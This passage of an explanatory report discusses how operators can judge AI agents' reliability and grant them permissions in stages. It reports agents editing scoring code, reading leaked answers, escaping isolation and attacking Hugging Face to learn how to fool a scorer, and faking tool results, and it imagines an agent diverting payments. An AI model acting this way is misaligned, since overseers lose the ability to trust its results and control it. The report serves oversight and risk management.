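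- Web-browsing agents went to the page where the test's own dataset was stored.
- Coding agents looked up the future version of the code they were supposed to fix.
- An agent asked to reproduce a figure by running a program read the result from a text file instead.
- Some agents changed the scoring code so that it reported success.

In each case the score alone would have suggested an able agent.

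Scores can also make agents look worse than they are. Tool errors accounted for more than half the failed tasks in some tests, and a scoring bug in one benchmark caused it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline customer service tasks in τ-bench and found that errors and ambiguities had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% frontier agents' ability to complete a task five times out of five. The transcripts from those tasks also contained failures that would probably be catastrophic with real customers, which the scores did not reflect.

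A correct result may also not show how the agent got there. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model looked for a leaked solution and didn't find it, so its final answer gave no sign that it had tried. A coding agent scores zero whether it makes a typing error or deletes a whole branch of a project, though an operator would react to these failures very differently.

These examples show what can happen but not how often, since Kirgis and colleagues were collecting threats to credible testing. They seem right that better tests won't be enough, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, and agents have already exploited scoring bugs that nobody had anticipated. An operator that inherits an agent can't redesign the old firm's tests, but it can read the transcripts of its own tests.

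### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the largest published review of agents' transcripts, tries to explain why AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

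OpenAI had already investigated the agents after their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. It paused some tests, fixed a security flaw and wiped the system the agents had used to communicate. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day the agents set up a new message board on the fresh system. OpenAI had fixed one flaw, but the agents still had a reason to look for others.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their main records were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, so no team could have read them all. The investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the transcripts, then read selected passages themselves.

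They also used random sampling to check for missing transcripts. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the first set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author.

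METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. More answers would therefore have been of little use, while details of the scorer might have helped them fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

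The agents' reasoning supports the same conclusion. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, which hardly separates the two motives. When it had to name each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

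METR hadn't checked these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The 100 agents also came from a single hour, so they may not represent the rest. The exact 60% therefore deserves little weight. The general conclusion is more reliable, because the agents' situation supports it even without the labels, and so does the fact that hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer.

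An agent's written reasoning can be misleading, but in this case it may have been more candid than usual. The agents worked hard to disguise their actions from the scorer, but a search found none that manipulated their written reasoning for the same purpose. The agents apparently didn't expect the scorer to read it.

Other parts of the record were less dependable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results the agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. Many transcripts were also missing some activity.

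The AI analysts made mistakes too. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 hits, but only three to six were real. The search for faked tool results missed some, including those by the agent that had started the message board. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysts, and METR could not rule out that an analyst had lied. A different model might have shared fewer habits with the agents under review.

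OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing. It acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

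The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

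## Deciding how much the agent may do

The freight company now has an estimate of the dispatch agent's failure rate, some evidence about its aims and a log that staff review. It still has to decide what the agent may do alone, and for routine bookings it can start with a short calculation.

### When unsupervised action pays

Suppose a correct action gains the company B and a wrong one loses L. If the agent gets a share p of its actions wrong, the average result per action is (1 − p)B − pL. This is above zero when

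p < B/(B + L)

Suppose a correct booking that the agent makes alone saves $30 of a dispatcher's time, and a wrong one costs $5,000 in penalties and replacement trucks. One wrong booking then cancels the savings from about 167 correct ones, so letting the agent book alone saves money only if the chance of a wrong booking is below 30/5,030, or about 0.6%.

The 400 clean bookings gave an average estimated failure rate of 0.25% and a 95% upper bound of 0.75%. The threshold lies between these figures, so the decision depends on which one the company uses. At 2,000 bookings a year, the company would gain about $35,000 if the true rate is 0.25% and lose about $15,000 if it is 0.75%.

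A company that could absorb a $15,000 loss might reasonably go by the average, which already accounts for the chance that the true rate is higher. The bound suits a company that would struggle with the loss or has to justify its decision to an insurer. The wait for the bound to fall below the threshold would also be short. That takes about 501 clean bookings, and the agent could make the remaining 101 in under three weeks while a dispatcher approves each one. A single failure would raise the number of bookings needed to about 794.

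The company could instead let the agent book only loads on which a mistake would cost at most $2,000, and pass the rest to a dispatcher. The threshold then rises to 30/2,030, or about 1.5%, and both figures fall below it. This works only if small loads save nearly as much time as large ones. If the agent saved $12 on each, the threshold would fall back to 0.6%.

These results assume that all 400 bookings came from the current version of the agent. If only the last 60 did, the average estimate is 1.6%, and neither figure passes even with the cap.

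The calculation also assumes that dispatchers never make mistakes. If they get 0.5% of bookings wrong and each mistake costs the same as one of the agent's, the agent could get up to about 1.1% wrong and still be cheaper.

### Where the calculation fails

Suppose one wrong booking could send hazardous cargo through a road tunnel and cost the company $5 million. The threshold would be about 0.0006%, and the company would need roughly 500,000 error-free bookings, or 250 years of work, to get the upper bound below it. Averages would also no longer be a good guide, because a company bankrupted by one booking can't recover the loss through later ones.

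The formula can also underestimate losses if failures are deliberate. It multiplies the failure rate by a typical loss, but an agent with a hidden aim could choose to fail only on the largest payment. If it diverted one payment of $200,000 in 2,000 bookings, the average loss would be $100 per booking, more than three times what the agent saves.

In both cases, the company should work out how much it could lose before anyone noticed. If the agent can pay out $2,000 a day and staff would discover a diverted payment within a working week, the company could lose about $10,000. If staff learned of the theft only when a carrier complained a month later, the company could lose over $40,000. A company that can afford the larger loss can let the agent make payments without being sure of its motives. Otherwise, the company should lower the cap or find a faster way to detect theft.

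### Five stages of permission

An operator can increase an agent's permissions gradually, as it would a new employee's. The table shows how this might work for bookings.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence that admits it | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read orders and quotes | Staff have replaced its credentials, read its instructions and memory, and started a log | It tries to reach data outside its job, so staff cut off its access |
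| Propose | Draft bookings for a dispatcher to make | It handles varied old orders well in a copy of the company's systems | It invents quotes or proposes forbidden bookings |
| Act with approval | Book after a person approves | Its drafts meet a pass mark that staff set beforehand | It acts without approval or misreports what it did |
| Act within caps | Book alone if a mistake would cost at most $2,000 | The upper bound on its failure rate is below the capped threshold, and approvers have caught most planted errors | It breaks a rule, fails repeatedly for one cause, or receives a major update |
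| Act freely | Book under the same limits as an experienced dispatcher | The bound is below the uncapped threshold, and the record includes large and unusual loads | It causes a large loss or starts a new kind of work |

The company should set the agent's stage of autonomy separately for each kind of action. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how easy they are to reverse, from reading records to creating other agents. Judging by actions alone, they consider an agent that reads records without supervision less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The dispatch agent might therefore book within caps on its own, need a clerk's approval for payments, and only propose changes to a carrier's bank details.

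The approval stage is easy to misjudge because reviewers may approve actions by reflex. Hsu and colleagues define five tiers of autonomy and classify an agent by how its reviewers behave. If the log shows reflexive approval, they place the agent in a more autonomous tier, whatever the software settings require. A clean record is also weaker evidence in that case, because reviewers may have missed some mistakes. The table therefore lists planted errors as a requirement before the agent may act alone.

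Their scheme never lets an agent act without limits. Even at the highest tier, software blocks any action outside the agreed boundary, and the agent must be able to stop safely when it can't continue.

An agent with a hidden aim could behave well until the company raises its limits, so the company should raise a cap only to an amount it could afford to lose.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The AI company Doctronic is using staged permission for a system that can renew existing prescriptions in Utah. The system can't issue new prescriptions or handle controlled drugs. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the first phase.

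Accounts differ on when the checks relax. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then 10% of subsequent ones. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes real-time reviews for the first 250 patients and reviews after the fact for the next 1,000.

After seven months, the system was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a reviewing physician asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians supported renewal 97% of the time. Physicians thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

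These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The 97% figure is also generous, because a case counted as a success if either physician approved. A review of 250 renewals also needs a standard for passing. Even if it found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, which might be acceptable for a skin cream but too high for a blood thinner.

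Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning may be sensible, but it would make the earlier reviews weaker evidence about the system that enters the second phase.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the programme only after the system was live, called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Office of AI Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, although outside testers found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack.

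### Expiry, updates and the first failure

Permission should run out after a set period even if nothing has gone wrong. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an organisation could automatically revoke an agent's reliability certificate after a certain number of days unless somebody renews it on fresh evidence. The freight company could enforce a similar rule by giving the agent a payment credential that expires after 90 days, so that the agent loses its authority if everyone forgets to review it.

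How operators respond to an update should depend on what changed. They would return the dispatch agent to the approval stage if it got a new model, but not if someone corrected a typo in a carrier's address.

A new version would need 202 clean bookings, or about five weeks of work, before it could act alone again under the $2,000 cap. If updates arrived every month, the agent would never leave the approval stage. With a lower cap that limited the loss from a mistake to $500, the threshold would be about 5.7%, and 52 clean bookings would be enough. The company could raise the cap again as the new version's record grew.

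After the first failure, the company should stop the agent from taking that kind of action, reverse whatever it can and save the log. It should then look for other bookings affected by the same problem. If the agent made one ordinary mistake in 401 bookings, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.2%. That is below the 1.5% threshold for booking within the cap, so the agent could resume capped booking once staff understood the mistake, but it would not qualify to book without the cap.

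The company should respond differently if the agent got around a check or lied about what it had done. Such a failure is evidence about how the agent behaves when a rule gets in its way, which a recalculated failure rate would not capture. The agent should go back to read-only access until somebody finds the cause.

### Limits that hold for any agent

A business often can't tell whether it is dealing with an agent. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) points out that some agents work inside a customer's own browser or phone, so the business may see only an ordinary logged-in customer.

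Loosemore recommends checking an agent's identity and delegated authority when it offers evidence of them. Before any action with serious consequences, he would also apply safeguards that work without such evidence: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person it acts for, a receipt and a way to undo the action. He is a founding partner of Public Digital, a consultancy that could gain business if organisations want help preparing for agents. His briefing doesn't test how well these safeguards work.

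A cap on single payments won't stop an agent from making twenty payments just below it, so the company also needs a daily limit on the total. That limit should apply to the customer's account, because an agent could otherwise get a new limit by using another name.

Narrow credentials prevent some actions altogether. If the dispatch agent's credential works only for approved carriers, the agent can't pay a stranger even if someone sends it a false email telling it to. Bengio and colleagues call this least privilege and list it first among their principles for managing the risks of agents. A narrow credential is more dependable than an instruction not to pay strangers, because the agent might ignore the instruction.

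The company should get a fresh confirmation by contacting the person through a channel the agent doesn't control. If the furniture retailer's agent asks to redirect a truckload of sofas, the company can call the retailer on a number it already has and read out the new address for confirmation. Businesses should save these calls for unusual or irreversible requests, or people will start agreeing without listening.

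A receipt lets the principal notice an action it didn't want. But an agent that manages the principal's inbox could delete an emailed receipt, so a text message to a person might be safer.

Delaying an action is often the best way to make it reversible. The company could hold the first payment to any new account for a day, or keep redirected sofas at its own depot overnight. If it could recover half the cost of each wrong booking, the threshold calculated earlier would rise from 0.6% to about 1.2%.

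The briefing isn't entirely consistent about agents without credentials. In its diagram, unsigned requests are rejected, but according to the text, many agents will look just like customers. The second view is more realistic. Loosemore also doubts whether methods that work for payments will work in areas such as health and housing, where a mistake may be much harder to undo.

### Banks and hospitals

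Banking and medicine have long dealt with unfamiliar systems that can do serious harm, but neither field has a settled set of rules for AI agents in the United States.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, covers how banks should manage statistical models. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If they urgently need it sooner, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They should understand and test models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

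However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls themselves. US banks therefore currently have less specific guidance on validating an agent that sends money than on validating a simple credit model. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that the regulators promised to ask for comments on generative and agentic AI soon. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

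For a hospital, the decision depends heavily on whether the software is legally a medical device. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, according to January 2026 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition, quoted in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. The National Law Review notes that the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates. An agent that orders a drug by itself is therefore much less likely to be exempt than a program that suggests one and explains why.

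Makers of regulated devices often need FDA authorisation before selling them. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. A pilot programme lets some companies collect real-world data on generative devices without prior authorisation.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on evaluating generative AI-enabled medical devices in a way similar to how doctors qualify. A device would first take tests of its knowledge and safety, then show that it works under clinical conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the clinical evidence could range from a test on old patient records to a full prospective study. One option in between is shadow deployment, in which a system runs alongside clinicians without affecting care. RAPS, a professional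 society for regulatory specialists, says the evaluation would cover the finished device as people will use it, not just the underlying model.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency received hundreds.

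A bank tests a model itself and may start using it early under limits, whereas the maker of a medical device generally has to satisfy a regulator before a hospital can buy it. The freight company's position is closer to the bank's, since no regulator will examine the dispatch agent for it. But the company can borrow shadow deployment from medicine by comparing the agent's proposed bookings with those its dispatchers make.

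### Whether checks can replace trust

Loosemore writes of well-behaved and hijacked agents, "Your checks protect you either way," which comes close to saying that a company needn't judge the agent at all if it checks every action. He is largely right about simple limits. Payment software can easily refuse every transfer above a cap or to an unapproved account, whatever the agent's motives.

Checks by people cost more. Suppose a dispatcher spends $10 worth of time checking each booking and catches 70% of the mistakes. Checking 2,000 bookings a year costs $20,000. If the agent gets 0.25% of them wrong, the checks prevent about $17,000 in losses, so the company would do slightly better without them. If it gets 0.75% wrong, they prevent about $52,000. The company therefore has to estimate the agent's reliability to decide whether checking is worthwhile, even though checking was supposed to make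 that estimate unnecessary.

Some actions are too fast or too complex for a person to check. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. Software can check such decisions against fixed rules, but it will miss anything the rules don't cover. Reid and colleagues point out that programmers can test code automatically, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. There may be no correct answer to compare a long-range plan with. Checking such work properly can take nearly as long as doing it.

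Finally, harm can build up through actions that are each acceptable. If the dispatch agent overpays the friend's carrier by $40 on each of 500 loads a year, the company loses $20,000 without any booking breaking a rule. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar problem in groups of agents. When one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, together they can do something that none of them has permission to do alone.

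Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% in one Dutch municipality after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The objections came from people using AI, not from agents acting independently, and many may have been justified. Checking whether each one was valid would not have reduced their number, and the municipality would have needed to monitor the total.

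A company that checks an agent's work relies on the person or program doing the checking. That person or program is usually easier to trust than the agent, since the company may have known its clerk for years and can read a ten-line payment rule in full. With good checks, the company needs very little trust in the agent for small payments to approved accounts. Choosing between carriers is harder to check because several choices may be reasonable each time, so the company still needs some reason to believe that the agent chooses fairly.
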